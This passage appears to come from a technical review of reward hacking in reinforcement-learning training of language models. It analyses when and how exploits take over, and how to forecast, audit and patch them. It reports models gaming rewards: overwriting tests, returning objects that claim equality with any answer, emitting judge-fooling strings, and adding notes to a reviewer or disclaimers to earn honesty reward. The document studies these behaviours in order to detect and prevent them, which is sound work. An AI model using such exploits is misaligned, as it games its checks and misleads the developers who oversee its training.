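A takeover can also look sudden on one horizontal axis and gradual on another. The following derivation is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose the exploit rate rises from a baseline of $p$ to $q$. Dividing all responses into those that use the exploit and those that don't splits the KL divergence from the starting policy exactly into

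$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,D_{\text{exploit}} + (1-q)\,D_{\text{other}}.$$

$D_{\text{exploit}}$ measures how much the policy has changed among responses that use the exploit, and $D_{\text{other}}$ does the same for the rest. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms add up to the minimum total change needed to reach rate $q$. The total change equals this minimum if the policy changes only how often it uses the exploit.

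The table gives the minimum cost for a baseline rate of 0.1%. The step counts come from the two-option example, assuming very large groups, an update that divides by the standard deviation, and five steps per unit of time.

| Exploit rate | Training steps | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 217 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 289 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 316 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 342 | 5.9 |

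The exploit rate's rise from 10% to 90% takes up 16% of the steps but 94% of the KL divergence. KL grows by 0.05 to 0.09 nats for each percentage point in that range, so the exploit rate rises almost linearly with KL. If responses that use the exploit have a constant gold reward and the other responses don't change, gold reward also falls almost linearly. The rise is fairly even in $d$ too, which is the square root of KL that Gao's formulas use. The exploit rate reaches 10%, 50% and 90% when $d$ is about 0.6, 1.7 and 2.4. A smooth gold curve in $d$ is therefore compatible with a takeover that lasted only 50 steps.

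This works only if the exploit accounts for most of the policy's movement. Some PPO runs with reward models moved about 150 nats, and 5.9 nats is only 4% of that. In a plot of such a run, the takeover would look abrupt against either steps or KL.

The log odds of the exploit, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, show early growth that an ordinary plot hides. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on an ordinary plot, but it increases the log odds by 4.6, slightly more than a rise from 10% to 90%. Deng and colleagues model training in log odds. Their simulator estimates each prompt's starting log odds from the initial policy's responses, then adds the changes predicted from training.

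### Where to put the threshold

Researchers can report very different onsets for the same curve. MacDiarmid and colleagues place onset where more than 2% of the episodes in a step contain a successful hack, whereas Deng and colleagues place it where half of all rollouts involve hacking. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues require two signals together, and at the most typical threshold for one of them, about 20% of responses earn the planted bonus. In the two-option example above, the exploit rate reaches 2% at step 247, 20% at step 301 and 50% at step 316.

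A low threshold suited MacDiarmid and colleagues because they wanted to know whether other misbehavior began at about the same time as hacking, and it did. But low thresholds are sensitive to chance. With 256 rollouts per step, a policy with a constant exploit rate of 1% will have a measured rate above 2% in about one step out of 22. Over 20 steps, it has a 60% chance of doing so at least once, which would count as onset even though the policy had not changed.

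The studies also count different things as hacks. In the experiments with overwritten tests, Deng and colleagues include some failed attempts and correct solutions with an overly lenient test function. This choice can matter more than the percentage. In Wu and Tang's runs, counting attempts would put onset within the first 10 steps, while counting successes would put it after about step 25.

Wang and colleagues estimate each bias's onset under 12 threshold combinations and interpret a narrow range of onsets as a sign of a sharp transition. By that standard, one lexical bias took over sharply (a range of 4 steps) and the format bias gradually (142 steps). But a wide range can have causes other than slow growth. The other lexical bias had a range of 46 steps, which they attribute to favored words appearing in some responses before the shortcut became stable.

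Even a single response can be hard to classify. Five of the researchers independently judged whether the planted feature was absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses, without knowing which stage of training each response came from. All five agreed on 71% of the responses, and almost all the disagreements were between neighboring levels. The exploit rate for a stylistic habit therefore depends on how strictly the habit is defined. This is less of a problem when the exploit is overwriting a test.

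### When errors can be extremely large

In the calculation above, a policy has to move several nats before a rare exploit dominates its responses. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that proxy reward can rise without a matching gain in quality even when the policy barely moves. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and their result applies when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

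Their proof picks a very high reward $t$ and raises the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$. Responses above $t$ are worth more than $t$ each, so this adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. If they originally had probability $s(t)$, the cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{s(t)}.$$

If $c = 10$ and the tail is heavy, with $s(t) = t^{-3}$, then at $t = 1{,}000$ the policy gives such responses 1% of the time and moves 0.15 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gives them once in 100,000 times and moves only 0.0003 nats, but its average reward still rises by at least 10. With the thinner tail $s(t) = e^{-t}$, the policy moves nearly 10 nats however large $t$ is.

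This failure fits neither model. Nearly all responses stay the same, so gold reward is flat and the exploit rate is tiny, while a handful of rollouts produce almost all of the gain in proxy reward. No function of the distance $d$ would describe this, because proxy reward can be arbitrarily high at almost any $d$.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. The smooth law of Aouad and colleagues relies on light tails too, since they assume that gold rewards are normally distributed.

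Independence requires more than an error that averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which quality has a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. Responses with a proxy reward above 1 have an average quality of about 0.7. For those with a proxy reward above 4, the average is about 0.3, because most are ordinary responses with large errors. Quality can therefore decline smoothly without heavy tails or an identifiable exploit.

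There are reasons to doubt that heavy tails cause failures in current training runs. The proof shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the example with $t = 1{,}000$, the policy would have to find responses that initially had a one-in-a-billion probability. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that KL is more likely to grow than to shrink to zero.

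The result also applies only when rewards have no practical upper limit, so it doesn't cover pass-or-fail tests or ordinary rubrics. GRPO adds some protection because a single extreme rollout in a group of 16 can't get an advantage above 3.9, however large its reward. Developers could also cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this distorts tasks where very large values are real, such as trading for profit.

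They also tested two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger reward model would overrate. The best example was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search was incomplete, so worse cases may exist, but heavy tails don't seem to be a problem for these models.

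If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that errors depended on quality, so optimizing for high error also selected features that made answers worse. This is close to the extremal Goodhart explanation. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have been heavy-tailed, unlike the open ones.

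### When the policy reaches a boundary

A second argument against smooth extrapolation holds even without extreme rewards or rare exploits. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies environments with a finite number of states and actions. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later actions less. Expected reward is then a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

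An optimizer that climbs the proxy reward as steeply as possible moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then has to turn and continue along it. True reward may rise before the turn and fall after it.

A simplified case with two features shows the change. Let $x$ be the accuracy of a policy's answers, which can't exceed 1, and let $y$ be the amount of padding. The proxy reward is $2x + y$, and the true reward is $x - y/2$. Starting from zero, steepest ascent raises accuracy twice as fast as padding until $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. By then true reward has risen steadily to 0.75. After that, only padding can increase, so true reward falls by 0.5 for each unit of padding and returns to zero at $y = 2$.

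In this example, the slope of true reward changes abruptly, though true reward itself doesn't jump. Before the turn it rises in a straight line, so a curve fitted to that part of the run would show no sign of the decline.

At the turn, the proxy reward's gain per unit of distance drops from $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$ to 1. Karwowski and colleagues use this kind of drop to derive a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward, viewed as vectors, is at most $\theta$, the rule stops the run when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector. Here $\theta$ is about 53 degrees and the threshold is about 1.79, so the rule stops the run exactly at the turn.

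In tests on randomly generated environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall. But because it has to guard against the worst true reward within the angle $\theta$, it often stopped too early, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% depending on the environment. If the assumed $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

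The experiments are also only indirect evidence about training runs. Karwowski and colleagues varied how strongly they regularized the policy and calculated a new policy for each setting, so their curves don't follow the steps of one learning process. A language model has far too many possible states for anyone to calculate the frequencies exactly, and estimating them from rollouts may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Language models also never give a response a probability of exactly zero, which should make the turns less sharp. Still, the geometry gives good reason to expect the slope to change whenever one desirable quality reaches its limit while the proxy keeps rewarding something else.

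Karwowski and colleagues also describe a jump between runs. A slight change in the proxy reward can move the best policy from one corner of the polytope to another, as it did in their smallest example. Two runs with nearly identical reward functions can therefore end with very different policies, even if each policy changes smoothly during training.

### Telling the models apart in a given run

If researchers can recognize an exploit, they can check how much of the decline it explains. Let $q$ be the exploit rate, $g_e$ the average gold reward of rollouts that use the exploit and $g_o$ the average for the others. The overall average is

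$$q\,g_e + (1-q)\,g_o.$$

Suppose average gold reward falls from 0.60 to 0.42 while an exploit spreads to 30% of rollouts. If those rollouts score 0 and the others still score 0.60, the exploit accounts for the whole drop. If both groups score 0.42, something else caused it. The comparison should use rollouts for the same prompts, because policies often use exploits on problems they can't solve. Repeating it for each known exploit would show whether one causes most of the drop or many contribute a little.

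Variation within prompts shows whether an exploit is spreading across all prompts at once. When half of all rollouts use the exploit, the variance within each prompt is 0.25 if the rate is 50% on every prompt, but zero if the policy always uses it on half the prompts and never on the rest. In Prime Intellect's runs, this variance peaked close to takeover, which fits an exploit that spread across prompts together. Plotting each seed separately would show whether a gradual change in the average comes from sudden takeovers at different times.

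KL divergence is another clue. An exploit that grows from a baseline of 0.1% of responses to 90% adds at least 5.9 nats, so if this happens within 20 steps, KL should rise by about 0.3 nats per step on top of the usual drift. Ordinary learning can cause a similar rise, so someone would have to read the responses to tell which it was. For heavy-tailed errors, researchers could compare the mean proxy reward with the median, since a few extreme rollouts would raise only the mean.

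A gradual change inside the model could also come before a sudden change in its outputs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, propose that before any hacking is visible, training against a proxy teaches a model to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the proxy will accept it. Testing saved checkpoints for these abilities could show whether they develop steadily while the exploit rate is still near zero. Developers who also save rollouts can count an exploit at every step once they know what to look for.

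## What early data can predict about later steps

Early measurements can predict a gradual decline because the growth of gold reward slows well before the peak. Dividing Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula by $d$ gives

$$\frac{R_{\text{RL}}(d)}{d} = \alpha - \beta \log d,$$

which is a straight line in $\log d$. Two exact measurements of gold reward therefore determine both constants, and with them the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Real measurements contain errors, which the exponential magnifies. The table uses the earlier illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for which the true peak is at $d = 10.3$.

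| Gold reward measured at | Error in the second measurement | Estimated peak | Gain left if the run stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 2$ and $4$ | none | 10.3 | 100% of peak |
| $d = 2$ and $4$ | 3% too high | 13.1 | 97% |
| $d = 2$ and $4$ | 10% too high | 28.9 | −9% |
| $d = 4$ and $8$ | 10% too high | 15.9 | 88% |

A small error does little harm because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. But a 10% error in an early measurement would keep the run going until the policy was worse than when it started. If $d$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, the run reaches $d = 4$ after 39% of the steps to the peak and $d = 8$ after 78%. More measurements would average out some of the noise, but a reliable estimate may still require training most of the way to the peak. The formula must also continue to hold, and Gao and colleagues warned that it might not if the policy starts to manipulate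 the proxy.

### A pilot run that misses the exploit

Fitting a better curve doesn't help with an exploit that the policy hasn't sampled yet, because the exploit has had no effect on any of the curves. Suppose a run has 256 rollouts per step, and the policy uses a certain exploit in one of every 500,000 rollouts, so $p = 0.000002$. The probability that $T$ steps contain no use of it is

$$(1-p)^{256\,T} \approx e^{-256\,T p}.$$

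A 1,000-step pilot run has 256,000 rollouts, and the probability that none of them contains the exploit is $e^{-0.512} \approx 0.60$. For a 5,000-step run, which has 1.28 million rollouts, that probability is $e^{-2.56} \approx 0.08$. If the exploit doesn't appear in the first 1,000 steps, it still has an 87% chance of appearing in the next 4,000.

An exploit that is sampled once won't necessarily take over. In the two-option calculation with groups of 16, an exploit this rare would take far more than 5,000 steps to become common. Something else would have to speed up its spread, such as prompts on which nothing else earns a reward, or ordinary training that happens to make the exploit more likely. The 0.60 is therefore the chance that the pilot gives no warning, and the danger in the longer run also depends on how much training amplifies the exploit.

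### What a clean record rules out

Seeing no exploits still puts an upper limit on how common they can be. If none appear in $N$ independent rollouts, the exploit rate $p$ is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, because the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-Np}$, which falls to 5% when $Np = 3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report that a complication has never happened to their patients.

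For the 1,000-step pilot, the limit is 3/256,000, or about one use in 85,000 rollouts. At that rate, the next 4,000 steps could contain about 12 uses. To be 95% confident that the exploit has at most a 5% chance of appearing in the rest of the run, a developer would need about 60 times as many clean rollouts as the run has left.

The limit doubles if the detector recognizes only half of the exploit's uses. It also rises because rollouts for the same prompt aren't fully independent, since the exploit may work only on certain prompts. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the pilot sampled only 16,000 prompts. If an exploit always appears on some prompts and never on others, the limit on the share of prompts where it appears is 3/16,000, or about one in 5,300.

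The policy also changes during training, which is the larger problem. The rule of three limits the average exploit rate over the pilot, not the rate at its end or later. Suppose the rate starts at 0.000002 and doubles every 500 steps, because training on correct answers also makes the exploit more likely. The pilot would contain 1.1 uses on average, with a 33% chance of containing none. The next 4,000 steps would contain about 377 uses, compared with 2 if the rate had stayed constant. Even at step 5,000, the exploit rate would be only 0.2%.

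A developer can avoid this problem by freezing a checkpoint and sampling from it repeatedly, though the result applies only to that checkpoint. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to forecast behavior that hasn't appeared in a frozen model's samples. The method estimates each prompt's probability of producing the behavior and extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that this probability exceeds for only one prompt in $n$. The method assumes that for large $n$, $-\log Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$.

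For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then $-\log Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the chance is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of dangerous answers were within a factor of 10 of the measured value. These forecasts assume that the later prompts come from the same distribution and that the model stays the same, but in a training run the model changes at every step.

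### Predicting which exploit comes first

Developers who already know of some exploits can measure them before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. They listed 14 kinds of response that can fool such judges, including a lone "{" and the opener "Thought process:". For each kind, they calculated its *exposure*,

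$$E = 256 \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use it and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of rewarded uses to expect in the first step.

An exploit took over in 12 of the study's 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take over had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6. Predictions of which exploit would take over were also recorded before ten further runs, and 9 of the 10 were correct.

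Exposure also predicted the time to onset. If an exploit needs about $C$ rewarded uses before it becomes noticeable, onset should come after roughly $C/E$ steps. In the main runs, the first exploits had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by onset, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. This agrees with the two-option calculation for small groups, in which the time to takeover is proportional to $1/p_0$.

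This result has three important limits. First, Lyu and colleagues had to make the exploits more common before training, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy used any of them. Even if the judge had accepted every such response, the exposure would have been less than 0.03. If takeover still took 500 rewards, onset would come after more than 16,000 steps, but their runs lasted only 300.

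High exposure also isn't enough on easy problems, where no exploit took over, even at exposures as high as 9.4. Finally, exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first takeover. In four runs where the researchers made only two exploits more common, the one that the judge accepted less often took over first. In three of these runs, the other exploit had replaced it by step 300, although its initial exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, GRPO favors another only if the judge accepts that one more often.

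### Simulating a run in advance

*SimHack* takes more of the training setup into account. Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate alone predicted onset poorly. That rate doesn't reflect differences between runs in learning rate, prompt order or number of rollouts. The finding is consistent with the result for exposure, which ranks exploits within one run.

Their simulator doesn't run a language model. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. Each simulated step has two parts:

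1. **Sampling.** The simulator draws the number of correct, hacked and other rollouts at random from the current probabilities of each prompt in the batch.
2. **Updating.** It calculates how each rollout's reward compares with others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities for all prompts.

The simulator makes these adjustments in log odds. Let $\Delta_t$ be the total change since the start of training in the log odds of correct and hacked rollouts, each relative to the "other" category. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

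$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens existing changes, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the sampled rollouts, so a successful hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimate how strong these effects are from reference runs that have already taken place.

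Their 325 runs cover 33 training recipes. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The median onset in 100 simulations differed from the median in real runs by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%. The rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets across recipes was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for the estimates from five real runs.

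These averages include a recipe for which both methods had no error because its onset never varied. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The comparison also favors the simulator, because the researchers split ten real runs into two groups of five and used one group to predict the other, so chance affects both the prediction and the result. If they had compared means instead of medians, the average of all ten runs would have predicted either group with exactly half the error, or about 13%. The simulator is therefore about as accurate as ten real runs could confirm. This is impressive, but a forecast can have half the error of five runs just by being less noisy.

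A cautious developer will care more about early onsets than typical ones. Deng and colleagues therefore scored forecasts of the 20th percentile of onset times, penalizing those that were too late more than those that were too early. On this score, the simulator was barely better than five real runs, with an average loss of 7.9% against 8.3%, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

They also used the simulator to choose the order of training prompts. With four orders chosen this way, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, which would move an onset from step 90 to about step 177. The policies also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. But the standard orders weren't all strong baselines, since one put the prompts with the most initial hacking first and another put easy problems first. The new orders only delayed hacking, because the loophole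 remained.

The simulator can take little compute to use. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. But measuring the starting probabilities requires a lot of sampling. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses for each of 992 problems, about 20 times as many responses as a 200-step run generates with 256 rollouts per step. When a prompt produced no hacks, they replaced the zero with a small positive number, so the simulator's starting point for the rarest exploits is partly a guess.

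### Testing what a model knows about the evaluator

Beigi and colleagues look for warning signs in the policy during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three known exploits, one of which was to return an object that claims to equal any expected answer. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same collection of problems and solutions and asked it about three things:

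- whether the solution really solved the problem
- whether the incomplete tests would accept it
- how it could pass the tests without solving the problem

Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The overall score, PRIME, is the share of known hacks on which the model scores at least 4 on all three questions.

On average, the model passed a fixed threshold for judging correctness at step 27, for predicting the tests at step 47, and for explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. The overall score reached 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps earlier. It reached 0.15 more than 60 steps before sustained hacking began, and 0.55 only about 20 steps before.

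The score gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was about 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. The 37% was higher than the 25% reached by checkpoints that had low scores but were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time.

The 40-step lead depends on the chosen thresholds. The researchers might also have detected the problem just as early with a complete set of tests, since the share of solutions that passed them peaked near step 100 and then collapsed. The score is therefore most useful when developers have examples of hacks but no practical way to measure true quality.

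A high score also doesn't always mean hacking is about to start. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to rewards from the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed near 0.73. The score seems to measure whether the model can hack, and the forecast holds only while training still rewards hacking.

The researchers also trained probes to measure the three abilities from the model's internal activations. The probes gave signals 4 to 7 steps earlier than the questions did. They worked nearly as well on a kind of exploit that the researchers had left out when building the probes. This is some evidence that the method isn't limited to known exploits, although all three exploits came from the same coding environment.

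Detecting simple hacks may not require such probes. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small GRPO run with Qwen2.5-0.5B in which the model learned to copy a value from the prompt. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did a simple check of the output. The experiment tests whether probes can recognize hacks better than a reader can, but it doesn't test whether they can predict hacks before they happen.

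### Estimating the rate of a rare exploit

Another approach is to make a rare exploit more common and then correct for the change. EleutherAI starts the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, and lets the model finish. If $y_i$ is the opening in attempt $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

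Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model would write the opening, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source of the openings would write it. If the model is a thousand times less likely than the source to write each opening, and 20% of attempts with these openings succeed, the estimate is 0.02%. This technique is called importance sampling. EleutherAI got the openings from a second copy of the model, which it had fine-tuned to write exploits.

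It tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B as fine-tuning on other kinds of exploit made the model more likely to hack.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were between 60 and 100,000 times too low, apparently because the first exploits were accidents. The openings contained deliberate reasoning about cheating, but of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 that EleutherAI examined, 62.5% followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits did. A low estimate early in a run is therefore no evidence that the run is safe, and ordinary sampling would be more accurate.

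The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploits would eventually exceed a rate of 10%. Of the 16 cases, each a kind of exploit in a particular model, the six that exceeded 10% all had steeper slopes than the ten that did not. But eight of those ten came from a model trained on ordinary data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to hack from one that wasn't. EleutherAI considers this too easy a test. The overall estimate also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose, so a slope based on so few checkpoints may be unreliable in a real run.

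### How far the forecasts reach

All four methods need some knowledge of the exploit, and their authors tested them over a few hundred steps.

| Method | What developers need first | Length of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | A list of exploits and the judge's acceptance rate for each | 300 steps |
| Simulation (Deng and colleagues) | Earlier runs on the same prompts, with the hacks labeled | 232 steps on average |
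| Questions to the model (Beigi and colleagues) | Examples of successful hacks | About 200 steps |
| Importance sampling (EleutherAI) | Examples of exploits to fine-tune on | 282 steps of fine-tuning, no reinforcement learning |

None of these tests covers an exploit that first appears after thousands of steps. Agents in the Qwen team's training found new ways to reach a solution after the known leaks were closed, and a simulator fitted to the old leaks would have no category for the new ones. Measurements of the starting policy have the same sampling limit as a pilot run. Lyu and colleagues estimated each exploit's frequency from 4,000 responses. By the rule of three, an exploit that never appears in that sample could still have a rate as high as 0.075%. At that rate, it would appear about once every five steps in a run with 256 rollouts per step.

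The forecasts are most useful for repeated runs on familiar tasks. A developer who has already seen an exploit take over can estimate how a new learning rate or prompt order will change when this happens. This is common because developers often train several models on similar environments.

### Stopping, auditing and patching

Stopping at a predicted peak is the natural policy if quality declines gradually, but a fixed stopping point can cut off runs that are still improving. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules on simulated training jobs, some of which declined after a peak while others kept improving. Stopping every job at a fixed point halted 64.5% of the improving jobs. Waiting for two consecutive falls in the evaluation score halted only 1.5% of them and caught 99.3% of the declining jobs. Evaluating after every 5% of a job saved 24% of the planned computation,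 compared with less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%.

These results assume the gradual model, because the researchers wrote the declines into the simulation. The healthy jobs also kept improving until the end. If a real run levels off and its scores vary only by chance, ten evaluations have a 77% chance of including two consecutive falls. The rule would then often stop a run that wasn't declining, though this does little harm if the run has finished improving. A rule with a guarantee, such as Karwowski and colleagues', gives up more improvement because it often stops too early.

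Stopping early also gives some protection against unpredictable exploits, because it limits the number of rollouts. In the pilot example, stopping at 1,000 steps instead of 5,000 cuts the chance of sampling the exploit from 92% to 40%. Stopping early doesn't help if an exploit takes over before the run ends.

Auditing doesn't require a forecast of when an exploit will appear. Suppose a reviewer reads $m$ random rollouts per step while the exploit rate $q$ rises from 0.1% to 10%. The expected number of exploits among them is $m\int q\,dt$. In the two-option example with very large groups and five steps per unit of time, this is

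$$10\,m\left(\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.9}} - \sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.999}}\right) \approx 3.0\,m.$$

With one audited rollout per step, the reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of seeing the exploit before its rate reaches 10%. With five per step, the reviewer has the same chance of seeing it before its rate reaches 1%. A faster takeover requires more audits. If the exploit's log odds rise steadily and its rate goes from 0.1% to 50% in 20 steps, the reviewer needs to audit about ten rollouts per step to have a 95% chance of seeing it before its rate reaches 10%.

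Auditing a small fraction of the 256 rollouts supplies the information about correctness that Moya and colleagues proved the training record lacks. But the reviewer has to recognize the exploit, which is easy when the model overwrites a test and hard when it adds a warm closing phrase. Audits of harder prompts should be especially useful, since exploits tend to spread there first.

Once an audit finds an exploit, developers can patch the environment and continue training, but the other exploits remain. If there are 20 equally rare exploits and any one of them appears every 100 steps on average, patching one raises the average wait to only 105 steps. Lyu and colleagues imitated a patch by rejecting one known exploit from the start of training. In three of four runs, exposure predicted which exploit would take over instead. Developers could rank the remaining exploits by exposure to decide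 what to patch next.

Patching also works less well if the policy has already learned to hack. Beigi and colleagues took a checkpoint from about step 180, when the hacking rate was around 40%, and blocked two of the three exploits. Within 60 steps, the model was using the third in 49% to 61% of its responses, depending on which exploit remained. In another test, they trained the model with the complete tests for 80 steps, which almost eliminated hacking, and then brought back the original reward. Sustained hacking returned after 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to emerge in the original run.

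Restarting from an earlier checkpoint avoids some of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a restart during the training of the model Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer, and adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned this behavior, and changed the environments.

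Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, reward hacks and faulty environments were appearing faster than its staff could filter or fix them. In April it froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

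How far back to restart depends partly on what the model has learned. In the runs of Beigi and colleagues, a checkpoint from step 150 would come before sustained hacking but well after the model could explain the exploits. Restarting from before step 100 would mean repeating at least 50 more steps of training, but the model might take longer to return to hacking. The researchers didn't compare restarts from different checkpoints, so the size of that benefit is unknown.
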